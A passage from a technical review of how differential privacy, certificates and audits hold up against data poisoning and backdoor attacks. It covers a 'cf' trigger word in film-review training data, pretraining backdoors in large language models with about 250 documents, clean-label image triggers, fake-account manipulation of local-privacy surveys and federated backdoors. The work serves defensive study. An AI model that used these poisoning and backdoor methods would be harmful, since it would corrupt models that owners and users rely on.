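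The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random position in some of the 67,349 training records and changed those records' labels to the attacker's class. The table gives averages over five training runs. An unpoisoned model trained without differential privacy was 95.8% accurate.

| Poisoned records | Success, no defence | Success, ε = 8 | Success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
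|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

With 67 poisoned records, the backdoor works almost every time without DP-SGD and hardly ever with it. With 673, DP-SGD stops about half of the triggered inputs, and with 3,367 it is useless. Testing only one of these budgets would have been misleading about the defence.

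The group privacy bound, which Waheed and colleagues say this pattern follows, does give weaker protection as the number of poisoned records grows, but it can't explain the measured success rates. At ε = 1 and 67 changed records, it allows the probability of a misclassification to grow by a factor of e^67, or about 10^29, so it sets no limit on the success rate, which stayed at 2.0%.

Changing ε also had surprisingly little effect on success rates, which differ by less than five points between the two settings in every row, even though the guarantee is far weaker at ε = 8. An owner worried only about poisoning would do better with ε = 8, which gives almost the same protection at 67 records and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 5.7.

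Waheed and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation based on gradients. They describe 67 poisoned records as a small set of outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, and 3,367 as a group large enough to push the model consistently in one direction. They did not test clipping and noise separately, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two stopped the smaller attacks.

The lowest success rates may partly reflect a bias in the private models. At ε = 1, these models misclassify about 10% of ordinary reviews. If the errors were spread evenly across both classes, about 10% of the triggered reviews would be assigned to the attacker's class even if the trigger had no effect. The actual figure of 1% to 2% suggests that the private models are biased towards the other class. Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned private model would show how large this bias is. The bias could account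 for a few percentage points, but not for the fall from 98.9% to 2.0%.

The word "cf" is also an easy trigger to defend against. ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model scores as out of place, kept the attack's success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every budget and lowered accuracy by about two points. It might do worse against a trigger made of ordinary words. DP-SGD doesn't depend on spotting the trigger, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a better trigger could make DP-SGD less effective too.

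Larger training sets may not protect larger models from poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) planted backdoors in language models during pre-training without differential privacy. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If attackers need a roughly fixed number of documents, a guarantee stated for a number of records is more relevant than one stated for a share of the data. But ε would have to be about 0.009 to keep the group privacy factor for 250 documents below 10. DP-SGD might stop such an attack at a much larger ε, as it did with 67 records on SST-2, but the privacy guarantee would not be strong enough to prove that the attack fails.

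### Poisoned semi-supervised learners

Carlini argued in 2021 that differentially private training could stop his attack only if the attacker inserted fewer than about three to five examples. He inferred this limit from the group privacy bound and did not test it by attacking a private model. On SST-2, DP-SGD stopped an attack that used 67 poisoned records at both values of ε, which shows that such an inference can be wrong.

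Those results don't show that DP-SGD would stop Carlini's attack, and nobody seems to have tested it on a poisoned semi-supervised learner. Clipping may help less in this setting because it mainly weakens examples with unusually large gradients, such as a review with the wrong label. In Carlini's chain of blended images, each image differs only slightly from one that the model already labels with confidence, so its gradient may not be unusually large. The grid backdoor uses pictures that mostly receive the correct pseudo-label, and a defence based on unusual losses failed to detect them.

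Noise could interrupt the chain by lowering the model's confidence, so that fewer blended images pass FixMatch's threshold of 0.95. Fewer clean images would also pass, so the owner would lose some of the benefit of the unlabelled data.

The labelled images are also hard to protect. DP-SGD can give a small ε with moderate noise partly because each step uses only a small random part of the data. But FixMatch draws 64 labelled images per step, so if only 40 images have labels, it has to repeat some within a step, and protecting them with a small ε would take a great deal of noise. An owner who trusts the labelled images could limit the guarantee to the unlabelled ones, of which FixMatch uses less than 1% per step on CIFAR-10. The first test would run this version of FixMatch against Carlini's 50 blends, with separate runs for clipping alone and for clipping with noise.

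## Certificates and audits: upper and lower limits for particular private models

DP-SGD stopped a backdoor that used 67 poisoned film reviews, but that experiment can't rule out a better attack with the same 67 reviews. A certificate can, because it proves that no attacker who changes up to k records can alter a particular prediction. In an audit, the auditor attacks the training procedure and measures how much a few records influence the model. The result is almost certainly a lower limit on that influence.

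### From a margin to a certified number of records

Private training is random, so models trained on the same dataset can classify a photograph differently. Suppose that 95% of training runs on clean data would produce a model that labels the photograph "dog", 3% "cat", and 2% something else. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing 25 records can multiply any probability by at most e^2.5, or about 12.2. The total probability of the wrong labels can therefore rise from 5% to at most 61%, which leaves "dog" with at least 39%. "Cat" can reach at most 12.2 × 3%, or 37%, so "dog" remains the most common label whatever the 25 records contain. With 26 changes, the lower limit for "dog" falls below the upper limit for "cat", and the proof fails. At ε = 1, the photograph's label is certified against only two changes.

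The certificate protects the most common answer over many training runs, not the answer of any one model. In the worst case this example allows, a single model would be wrong 61% of the time. To get the protection, the owner has to train many private models and let them vote. Publishing all the votes reveals more about each record than publishing one model would, so the ε of a single run would understate the privacy loss.

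*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general test. Let a be the top answer's share of runs on clean data and b the runner-up's share. Let δ_k(ε) be the smallest δ for which the privacy inequality holds after k changes, at a given ε. The prediction survives k changes if

max_ε e^(−ε)(a − δ_k(ε)) + max_ε e^(−ε)(1 − b − δ_k(ε)) > 1

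The first term is the lowest share the top answer can fall to. The second is the lowest combined share of all answers except the runner-up, so the runner-up gets at most 1 minus this amount. The sum exceeds 1 exactly when the top answer must stay ahead. Each term uses whichever ε gives the strongest limit, which is better than fixing one pair of ε and δ in advance.

### How many poisoned records land in a batch

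For DP-SGD, Saxena and colleagues calculate δ_k directly instead of scaling up the guarantee for one record. This helps because poisoned records rarely appear in the same batch. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each image has a 0.256% chance of entering a given training step. If 20 images are poisoned, about 95% of steps contain none of them, 4.9% contain one, and 0.12% contain more than one. The calculation weights each possibility by its probability, assumes each poisoned image can shift the summed gradient by one clipping norm, and combines the results over all steps.

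Liu, Cullen and colleagues had tried something similar in *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023), but their proof wrongly assumes that k changed records can shift the summed gradient by at most one clipping length. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient separately, so the true limit is k lengths. With σ = 3 and 20 poisoned records in one batch, the noise's standard deviation is 0.15 times the largest possible shift, but the proof takes it to be three times. The method can therefore certify a model against more poisoned records than the mathematics supports.

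Saxena and colleagues repair the proof by replacing σ with σ/k. The repaired proof is valid but pessimistic, because it treats a batch with one poisoned image as if it contained all 20. Their own calculation avoids both problems, and they report higher certified accuracy than the earlier accounting gives. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the voting models classify correctly with a certificate that covers a given number of changes.

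They also show that their certificate is the best possible for any method that uses only DP-SGD's settings and the vote shares. A larger certified number would need more noise, shorter training, or facts about the particular data and network.

### Private models compared with partitioned voting

The main alternative is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021. It uses the same kind of majority vote as Gosch and colleagues' certificate for graph neural networks, but divides whole training records rather than labels among the models, so each changed record can alter only one vote.

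Saxena and colleagues compared DP-SGD with DPA, using 100 partitions on CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 on MNIST. All the models started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. The paper plots certified accuracy but doesn't tabulate it, though its settings are enough to roughly calculate the most that each method could certify.

When DP-SGD samples a small fraction of the data at each step and adds a lot of noise, it behaves almost like full-batch gradient descent with Gaussian noise. This approximation gives the limits below for eight passes through CIFAR-10, assuming that every model agrees on the photograph and that the owner wants 99.9% confidence in the DP-SGD vote share.

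| Models trained | Images per DPA model | Most changes DPA can certify | Most changes DP-SGD can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 49 | about 30 |
| 200 | 250 | 99 | about 37 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 499 | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 4,999 | about 65 |

DPA's certified limit grows in proportion to the number of models, but each model then trains on less data, so the models soon become too inaccurate to agree. With DP-SGD, every model trains on the full dataset, but the certified limit grows slowly because extra runs only make the owner more certain that the top answer's true share is close to 100%. Even after 100 unanimous runs, the owner can conclude only that the share is at least 93%.

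DP-SGD also trains each model on 50,000 images, so 100 runs take far more compute than training 100 DPA models for the same number of passes. Its certificate counts a replaced image as two changes, while Saxena and colleagues' analysis of DPA counts it as one. If the attacker replaces images, the first row becomes about 15 for DP-SGD and 49 for DPA. DP-SGD looks better for an owner who already needs private training, or whose task is too hard to learn from a few hundred images.

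These limits of a few dozen changes are higher than group privacy alone would give. One of these private models has an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 0.00001, for which group privacy would certify about a dozen changes from 100 unanimous runs. But 30 images are only 0.06% of CIFAR-10, fewer than Carlini's 50 blends or the 100 images of the grid backdoor. Training for 15 passes instead of eight would lower the limits by about a quarter at the same vote shares.

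### When the attacker may change each image only slightly

A backdoor attacker alters the test image as well as the training data. Owners don't know the trigger, so they can't add it to each test image and use the ordinary certificate to certify the clean models' answers against changed training data. Saxena and colleagues therefore also add random noise to each test image. The combined certificate covers a certain number of changed training records and every trigger up to a certain size.

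Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify models against similar attacks without DP-SGD. They train each model on a small random sample of the data, called a bag, and add noise to the images in it instead of to the gradients. The mathematics is closely related to differential privacy. They assume the attacker can replace training images but not add or remove any, and that each altered image stays within a set distance of the original.

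With pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit by about 9 of 255 brightness levels. Limiting the attacker to this distance makes a large difference. If 2% of the training images are poisoned and each bag holds 50 images, about 36% of bags contain no poison. With a certificate based on sampling alone, we must assume that one poisoned image controls a model's result, so the attacker could change the answers of the other 64% of models.

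If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each image, an image that the attacker has moved by a distance of 1 often looks like a possible noisy version of the original. By Rose and Oprea's formula, the attacker can then change at most about 48% of the answers. In a two-class problem, that is just below the 50% at which no certificate is possible, so a photograph has a certificate if more than 98% of the clean models agree on it.

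On MNIST-17, which contains only the digits 1 and 7, Rose and Oprea report certified accuracy above 45% against a clean-label backdoor with 2% of the training images (about 260) poisoned. The attacker could change each of these images, and the test image, by a distance of 1. An older method, RAB, which adds noise to the entire training set without sampling, had no useful certified accuracy when more than 0.5% of the images were poisoned.

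These 260 images cannot be compared with the few dozen in the table, because Saxena and colleagues' DP-SGD certificate allows arbitrary changes to each record and covers a ten-class problem. When Rose and Oprea let the attacker move MNIST images by a distance of 2, their certificate was hardly better than sampling alone. They trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

Practical triggers are often larger than those the certificates cover. The grid trigger used against FixMatch brightened pixels by up to 20 levels. Even if it covered only one pixel in 16 of a CIFAR-10 photograph, it would move the image by a distance of about 1.1, more than twice the 0.5 that Rose and Oprea allow for backdoors on that dataset.

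### Measuring influence by planting records

A certificate may cover at most 30 poisoned records because 31 can do real damage, or because the proof leaves out facts about the data that could raise the limit. An audit gives some evidence about which is more likely.

In Jagielski and colleagues' audit of DP-SGD, the auditor trains many models on a clean dataset and many on a copy in which k records have been replaced with poison. A test then labels each model "poisoned" or "clean". Let p0 be the share of clean models that the test labels poisoned, and p1 the share for poisoned models. If δ is zero, group privacy implies

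ε ≥ ln(p1/p0)/k

Suppose the auditor plants two records, and the test labels 5% of the clean models and 60% of the poisoned models as poisoned. Then ε must be at least ln(12)/2, or about 1.24, because no training procedure with a smaller ε could produce that difference.

These percentages come from a limited number of runs, so the auditor replaces p1 with a lower confidence limit and p0 with an upper one. With 500 models of each kind and 99% confidence, p1 could be as low as 54% and p0 as high as 8%, which lowers the estimate from 1.24 to about 0.95. With the same number of models and one planted record, even a test that never confuses the two groups can't show an ε above 4.54. Planting more records makes the models easier to tell apart, but the formula divides the result by the number of planted records, so with eight records this ceiling falls to 0.57.

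### Points that survive clipping

An ordinary backdoor performs badly in this audit. When Jagielski and colleagues placed a white square in the corner of clothing pictures, the measured ε was at most 0.11, even with clipping and no noise. Training without noise has no finite ε, so the attack revealed almost none of the influence that a record could have.

In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its features multiplied by a factor that grows with the model's error. Ordinary backdoors rely on making this factor large by pairing an unusual image with a wrong label. Without clipping, doubling the factor halves the number of poisoned examples needed. Clipping removes that advantage, so the attacker has to choose a better gradient direction.

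The ClipBKD attack uses singular value decomposition, which splits data into directions of high and low variation, to find a direction in which the clean data hardly vary. In centred photographs of clothing, for example, a corner pixel may be black in nearly every picture. Clean examples barely affect the parameter attached to that pixel, so even a small change caused by a poisoned example stands out. ClipBKD makes an artificial example that points in the low-variation direction, scales it to about the same length as ordinary examples, and gives it the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The auditor inserts k identical copies into the training data.

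To decide whether a model is poisoned, the test compares the model's outputs on the artificial example and on a blank input. Jagielski and colleagues first trained 500 clean and 500 poisoned models to choose a threshold, then another 500 of each to measure p0 and p1. Choosing the threshold on separate models prevents a lucky choice from inflating the result.

### What the first audit measured

The experiments used 6,000 pictures of T-shirts and trousers from FashionMNIST, 10,000 pictures of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, and 10,000 shopping records from Purchase-100. The poisoning budgets were one, two, four and eight records, at most 0.13% of the clothing pictures. The models were logistic regression and neural networks with 32 hidden units, which for CIFAR-10 were added on top of a pre-trained network.

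The table shows the highest ε that ClipBKD measured at any of the four budgets, for small networks with a clipping limit of 1.

| Proven ε | FashionMNIST, same starting parameters | FashionMNIST, random start | Purchase-100, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| No noise | 4.54 | 0.42 | 3.08 |

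When the proven ε is 8 and every run starts from the same parameters, the audit's measured value is 1.85. The true ε of that procedure therefore lies between 1.85 and 8, with 99% confidence. Better analysis might still reduce the proven value, but by at most a factor of about four, whereas earlier improvements reduced it by a factor of more than 1,000.

On FashionMNIST, random starting parameters hide much of the poison's influence because they make clean models differ more from one another. The proofs for DP-SGD assume that the attacker knows the starting parameters, so they do not account for this randomness. The starting parameters mattered less on Purchase-100, where training ran longer and a penalty limited large parameters.

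The clipping limit had a similar effect. At a proven ε of 4 with a random start on FashionMNIST, the measured value was 0.08 for a limit of 0.5, 0.20 for 1, and 0.54 for 2. A tighter limit probably lowers the measured value because it shrinks both the poison's effect and the added noise, while the randomness of the starting point stays the same and hides more of that effect. All these models reached 96% to 98% accuracy on their training data, so an owner who looked only at accuracy and ε would not notice that some settings expose planted records more than others.

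### More control for the auditor, higher measurements

The gap between measured and proven values narrows when the auditor controls more of the training process. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits by what the auditor can see and change. An auditor may see the model after every step or only at the end, and may plant an actual image or directly choose the gradient that a planted record contributes.

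Nasr and colleagues showed in 2021 that an auditor who chooses the gradients, a setting that matches the assumptions of the proof, can measure an ε close to the proven one. At each step, the auditor can insert a gradient of the maximum length in a direction that clean data don't use, then look for it in the noisy total. To get this close, their audit needed a worst-case dataset and many training runs. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) addressed both limitations by using knowledge of how DP-SGD adds noise, whereas earlier audits treated every private procedure alike. They recommend such audits for finding programming errors, since a measured ε above the proven one means that the software doesn't provide the promised privacy.

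Someone who uploads pictures to the web normally can't choose the gradients, which the victim's own program computes, and sees at most the finished model. Audits with chosen gradients come close to the proven limit, which shows that the general proof has little slack, but they don't show that a data poisoner can have the same influence.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, gave their auditor powers closer to a poisoner's. The auditor can't look inside the trained model or insert gradients, but can choose harmful starting parameters. At a proven ε of 10, they measured an ε of 6.48 on the full MNIST dataset and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. With only 1,000 training records, the values rose to 7.21 and 6.95. Choosing the starting parameters is a strong power, but an attacker could plausibly have it if the victim downloads a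 pre-trained model the attacker published.

Modi and colleagues repeated ClipBKD at a proven ε of 10 with larger networks than the 2020 audit used. They measured an ε of 3.46 on MNIST and 2.93 on CIFAR-10. With a single randomly mislabelled picture, they measured 2.45 and 0.47. Every run started from the same ordinary parameters, so the lower values fit the pattern that auditors with less control detect less influence. But the studies also used different networks, numbers of runs and statistical methods, so control alone doesn't explain the differences in their results.

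The 2026 values are also less certain than those from 2020. Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with the planted record and 200 without it. They then chose the best of several tests on the results and used a Gaussian curve to extrapolate beyond their measurements. They acknowledge that these shortcuts can inflate the estimates. Without them, even perfect detection with 200 models of each kind could show an ε of at most about 4 at 95% confidence. They say the same shortcuts were used in a 2025 audit that came close to the proven value when the auditor saw only the final model.

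### Removing the records that an audit would plant

Modi and colleagues mainly wanted to lower the measured ε without weakening the proven one. Their version of DP-SGD regularly drops the records in each class whose gradients contain the largest single entry. On CIFAR-10, it dropped five images per class after each pass through the data, removing 10% of the training set by the end.

Filtering can invalidate a privacy proof, because one planted record might change which other records are dropped. Modi and colleagues avoid this by scoring each record using only that record and the current private model. Suppose a dataset has records with scores 9, 5 and 3, and an attacker adds one with a score of 7. If the filter drops the two highest-scoring records, only the 3 remains in the clean dataset, while the 5 and the 3 remain in the altered one. The filtered datasets still differ by one record, so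 the original ε remains valid.

With this filter, the ε measured by ClipBKD fell to zero on both datasets, but the mislabelled picture still gave a measured ε of 0.69 on MNIST. Test accuracy dropped from 98.6% to 97.9% on MNIST and from 71.0% to 70.9% on CIFAR-10. In separate tests on Purchase-100 at ε = 10, filtering lowered accuracy by more than four points.

The filter may also help against poisoning, since it removes records with unusually large gradients. Modi and colleagues point out that older poisoning filters often need at least 1% of the data to be poisoned to detect it, whereas theirs can catch a single record. But Carlini's blends, or correctly pseudo-labelled pictures with a grid, might not have large enough gradients for the filter to remove them. A measured ε of zero means only that these particular audits found no leakage, and the true ε could still be as high as 10.

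### Detectable influence and wrong answers

An audit counts any consistent difference between models as influence. Suppose a planted record raises a model's probability for a wrong class from 0.10 to 0.12, when it normally varies by about 0.002 between runs. The auditor could identify the poisoned models almost every time, even though none of them would give a wrong answer. ClipBKD also tests the models on an artificial input that no ordinary user would submit. A measured ε of 1.85 therefore doesn't mean that an attacker with a few records could make the model misclassify a chosen photograph.

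An attack can also do serious harm yet produce a very low audit result. In Waheed and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, 673 poisoned records made a backdoor work on 50.2% of triggered reviews at ε = 1. Even if a clean private model gave the attacker's answer only 0.1% of the time, the audit formula would yield a lower limit on ε of ln(502)/673, or less than 0.01. The formula divides the attack's effect among all 673 records, so it measures the minimum influence per record rather than the total damage.

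## Poisoned data that the privacy guarantee does not cover

The group privacy bound and the certificates limit what an attacker can do with k poisoned records, but only if every poisoned record passes through the private procedure and counts as one protected unit. These conditions can fail in at least three ways. Someone who is supposed to add noise before sending data may skip that step, one participant in shared training may hold hundreds of records, and some private methods also learn from public data, which the guarantee does not cover.

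### Randomised response

In the experiments so far, a trusted owner held the raw data and added the noise. In local differential privacy, each person adds noise to their own data before sending it, so the collector never sees the true data. Google has used this method to collect default homepages from Chrome, and Apple has used it to find popular emojis, according to *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019).

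The classic method is randomised response. Each person's answer to a yes/no question is coded as +1 or −1. Their device sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 0.5 it sends the true answer 62% of the time, and at ε = 0.1 only 52.5% of the time.

The false reports pull the average towards zero. To correct for this, the collector multiplies the average report by

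(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

which is about 4.1 at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.1. The correction works well if everybody follows the rules, but it also multiplies any report that an attacker chooses freely.

Suppose 1% of users have the true answer −1 but want to raise the estimated mean. If they tell their devices +1 and let the devices add noise as usual, the estimate rises by 0.02 on average, as it would in an ordinary survey. If they bypass the noise and always send +1, the estimate rises by more:

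| ε | Multiplier | Shift from a false answer sent through the noise | Shift from a chosen report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Stronger privacy thus makes this manipulation easier, which is the opposite of what happens with a trusted owner.

The group privacy bound doesn't apply to people who skip the noise. Suppose ten people have a true answer of −1, and ε = 0.1. If they lie but let their devices add noise, the probability that all ten reports are +1 rises from about 0.06% to 0.16%, a factor of e^1, which is the most the bound allows. If they skip the noise and report +1 directly, the probability rises to 100%, a factor of about 1,700.

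Random error also grows with the multiplier, so it can hide a small attack. With 10,000 users and ε = 0.1, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.2, roughly the same as the shift that 100 attackers cause. Collecting data from more users reduces the random error but not the shift caused by a fixed share of attackers. With a million users, the standard deviation falls to 0.02, but attackers making up 1% of users can still shift the estimate by 0.21.

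### No local protocol avoids the problem

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that a cleverer protocol can't help the collector much if each user sends a single message in one round of communication. Any ε-private way of reporting one bit is equivalent to randomised response followed by processing that doesn't use the bit again, so an attack on randomised response also works on the other protocols.

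The attacker picks m of the n users at random and has them all send +1. Suppose a million users have answers that average zero, ε is 0.5, and the attacker controls 10,000 of them. About half of the 990,000 honest users also send +1, which makes about 505,000 such reports. An honest population whose true mean is 0.04 would produce about the same number, so the collector cannot reliably tell the two cases apart.

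For small ε, the unavoidable error is therefore roughly

(1/ε) · (1/√n + m/n)

leaving out constants. The first part is ordinary noise, and the second comes from manipulation. The formal theorem is weaker than this might suggest, because it guarantees an error of this order only with probability 1/78, either with the attack or without it. It shows how the damage grows but says little about how often a particular attack succeeds.

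Questions with many possible answers are more vulnerable. Cheu and colleagues show that with d possible answers, m attackers among n users can distort the estimated frequencies by about m√d/(εn) in total, compared with m/n if they give false answers but still apply the required noise. With 100 possible answers and ε = 0.5, the first distortion is 20 times the second. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about 5% of users could prevent the collector from learning anything useful about the frequencies. With 10,000 possible answers and the same ε, about 0.5% would be enough.

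The simplest extension of randomised response, which sends one noisy bit for every possible answer, allows about √d times the unavoidable distortion. The more resistant protocols reduce each user's report to a single bit.

The results also apply to averaging gradients, a basic step of model training. If each user adds noise to a gradient locally, attackers can shift the average by an amount proportional to m/(εn). Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that users' software really adds the noise, or using cryptographic methods that imitate a trusted collector.

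### Promoting a chosen item with fake accounts

Cheu and colleagues study an attacker who tries to maximize the error, while Cao and colleagues study one who tries to make particular items, such as a phishing page, look popular. The second attacker knows the protocol but not the honest users' data, and adds fake accounts instead of taking over existing ones.

One protocol that fake accounts can poison is optimised unary encoding. Each user's device makes a list with a 1 for the user's own item and a 0 for every other possible item. It then keeps the 1 with probability ½ and changes each 0 to a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). An attacker's fake account sends a 1 for every item it wants to promote, and adds 1s at random positions so that the total number of 1s looks normal.

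For r promoted items whose true shares add up to f, fake accounts that make up a share β of all users raise the estimated shares by a total of

β(2r − f) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1)

Fake accounts that enter a false item but still add the protocol's noise raise the total by only β(1 − f), whatever the value of ε. The table applies these formulas to one item with a true share of 1% when 5% of the accounts are fake.

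| ε | Estimated share, lie sent through the noise | Estimated share, crafted report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 106% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 26% |
| 1 | 6% | 17% |
| 4 | 6% | 11% |

A share above 100% is impossible, so a collector would notice the most extreme result. Rescaling the estimates so that none is negative and they add up to 100% weakens the attack but does not stop it. In an experiment on census data with ten promoted items, 5% fake accounts and ε = 1, rescaling reduced the items' total gain from 158 percentage points to 46.

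Cao and colleagues also tested a filter that looked for groups of items appearing together in suspiciously many reports. It removed nearly all the attack's gain in the same experiment. But an attacker could evade the filter by having each fake account promote only some of the ten items, and the filter missed attacks that promoted only one or two items. With both defences in place, the attack still gained 43 percentage points against another protocol, which compresses each answer with a hash function.

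A 5% budget requires many fake accounts, about 53,000 for the synthetic dataset of a million honest users. Cao and colleagues quote prices of $0.004 to $0.03 per Hotmail account, so the total would be between about $200 and $1,600. Phone-verified accounts cost more.

Collectors often want only a list of the most common items. On all three datasets, 5% fake accounts were enough to put ten randomly chosen items into the top 15, and the value of ε made almost no difference. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) describes attacks on estimated means and variances that work better at large ε. Stronger privacy therefore makes it easier to manipulate randomised response and the frequency estimates above, but it does not help every attack on local privacy.

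### Records and participants in federated training

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many participants, who train it on their own data and send back updates. The server averages the updates and repeats the process. There are two common ways to make this private.

In one form of differentially private federated learning, the server clips each participant's update and adds noise to the total, so the privacy guarantee covers each participant's whole contribution. An attacker who poisons every local record, or even sends an update that no real data could produce, still counts as one change. The guarantee holds even when participants are dishonest, provided the server is honest. However, each account counts as a separate participant, so an attacker who registers 50 accounts makes 50 changes.

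In the other, each participant runs DP-SGD locally. Researchers often call this local differential privacy too, but it protects single records within a participant's dataset rather than the whole message, and only if the participant's software follows the procedure. If one participant poisons 100 images and ε is 3, the group privacy factor is e^300, whereas participant-level protection at the same ε gives a factor of e^3, or about 20.

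In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) tested both methods against backdoors. In one experiment, 2,400 participants held 100 handwritten digits each, and the trigger was a single white pixel. In another, 100 participants held 500 CIFAR-10 images each, and the attacker wanted the model to classify red cars as cats. One attacker took part in every round and enlarged its update to outweigh the others. The table shows the backdoor's success rate, followed by the model's ordinary accuracy.

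| Defence | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88%, 92% | 90%, 84% |
| Server clips updates, no noise | 7%, about 90% | 26%, about 84% |
| Participants add noise, ε = 3 or 2.5 | 10%, 62% | 10%, 67% |
| Participants add noise, ε = 7.5 or 7 | 47%, 82% | 43%, 79% |
| Server adds noise, ε = 3 or 2.8 | 6%, 78% | 8%, 78% |
| Server adds noise, ε = 8 or 6 | 38%, 83% | 48%, 82% |

The first ε in each row is for the digits. (Elsewhere in the paper, the accuracy of 62% appears as 69%.)

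Naseri and colleagues conclude that both forms of privacy stop backdoors better than clipping alone. On the digits, this holds for the looser clipping limit they use in the comparison, which let the backdoor succeed 37% of the time. The tighter limit shown in the table was almost as effective as server noise at ε = 3, and the model was about 12 points more accurate than with the noise. An owner concerned only about this attack would do better to clip more tightly and leave out the noise.

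Server noise was less effective in a word-prediction experiment with about 51,500 Reddit users. At ε = 1.2, three backdoors that had succeeded about 80% of the time still succeeded 39% to 50% of the time. More attackers also weaken the defence. When 10 of 100 participants attacked the digit model, server noise at ε = 3 reduced the backdoor's success from 67% to 20%. The factor for ten participants is e^30, so the privacy guarantee can't explain this reduction, and clipping probably accounts for much of it.

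The figures for noise added by participants assume that the attackers add it too. When Naseri and colleagues let the attackers skip this step, the backdoor worked better than it did with no defence, probably because honest participants sent clipped and noisy updates while the attackers' updates kept their full strength. Attackers gain influence in the same way under randomised response when only honest participants follow the protocol.

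### Certificates for federated models

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, carry the group privacy argument over from records to participants. Let a be the model's confidence in its top answer, averaged over many training runs, and b its average confidence in the runner-up. The answer with the highest average confidence stays the same as long as the number of attackers is below

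K = (1/(2ε)) · ln[(a(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(b(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

Their main image experiment had 200 participants and a model that told the digits 0 and 1 apart. The largest certified number of attackers was about four, or 2% of the participants, at ε ≈ 0.63, and the model was 97% accurate on clean data.

The number is so small because the researchers, with only 200 participants, set δ to 0.0029. At that δ, the formula gives K ≈ 4.5 even for a model with complete confidence in the right answer (a = 1 and b = 0). Lowering ε to 0.3 raises this limit to about 8, but the extra noise makes the model less confident, and the certified number fell in the experiments. It also fell when participants had very different data.

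Like the certificates for DP-SGD, this one requires training many models, which adds to the privacy loss. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000. If the privacy losses are simply added together, 1,000 runs at ε = 0.63 have a total ε of 630.

Xie and colleagues also prove a version for individual records, which assumes that attackers can change their data but still run the private training program correctly. They consider this realistic because participants' devices often run predefined software. The assumption may hold for an ordinary user with an unmodified phone, but it fails for an attacker who can change the program, and such an attacker has the most to gain.

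### Public data in PATE

PATE, the method that Berthelot and colleagues combined with MixMatch, labels examples for a student model using noisy votes from teacher models. According to *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), each teacher trains on a separate group of private records, but the student's examples are public. The teachers label only some of these public examples, so the student usually uses semi-supervised learning.

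Changing one private record affects at most one teacher, so it can change at most one vote on each example. *DPlis* (2021) explains that the student is private because it learns only from public data and from labels that the privacy guarantee already covers.

For a fixed public dataset U, the guarantee says that

Pr[M(D, U) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′, U) ∈ S] + δ

where D and D′ differ in one private record. U is the same on both sides. If an attacker replaces it with a poisoned version, the inequality still holds for that version, but it places no limit on how much the student changes. Reducing ε from 8 to 0.1 would not add any such limit.

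No published experiment seems to have poisoned PATE's public data, so how well such an attack would work can only be inferred. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) audits PATE with poisoned records, but it puts them in the private data to measure leakage.

The grid backdoor looks like the more dangerous of the two attacks on semi-supervised learning. An attacker would publish pictures of horses with a faint grid, and the teachers would probably label correctly any of these pictures that they labelled. The student would then learn from a clean-label backdoor. The grid also worked in ordinary labelled training. The noise in the vote would not stop the attack, because the attacker wants the teachers to give the correct label.

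Carlini's chain of blended images might work less well. It needs a starting image that the teachers have labelled, and the attacker may not know which public images the owner will submit to the vote. If the owner submits the target photograph, the teachers will probably label it correctly, which gives the student direct evidence against the attacker's label. An advanced version of PATE returns a label only when the teachers largely agree, so it would probably return none for a half-frog, half-dog image. But if the owner leaves that image in the unlabelled data, the student could still pseudo-label it and pass the wrong label along the chain.

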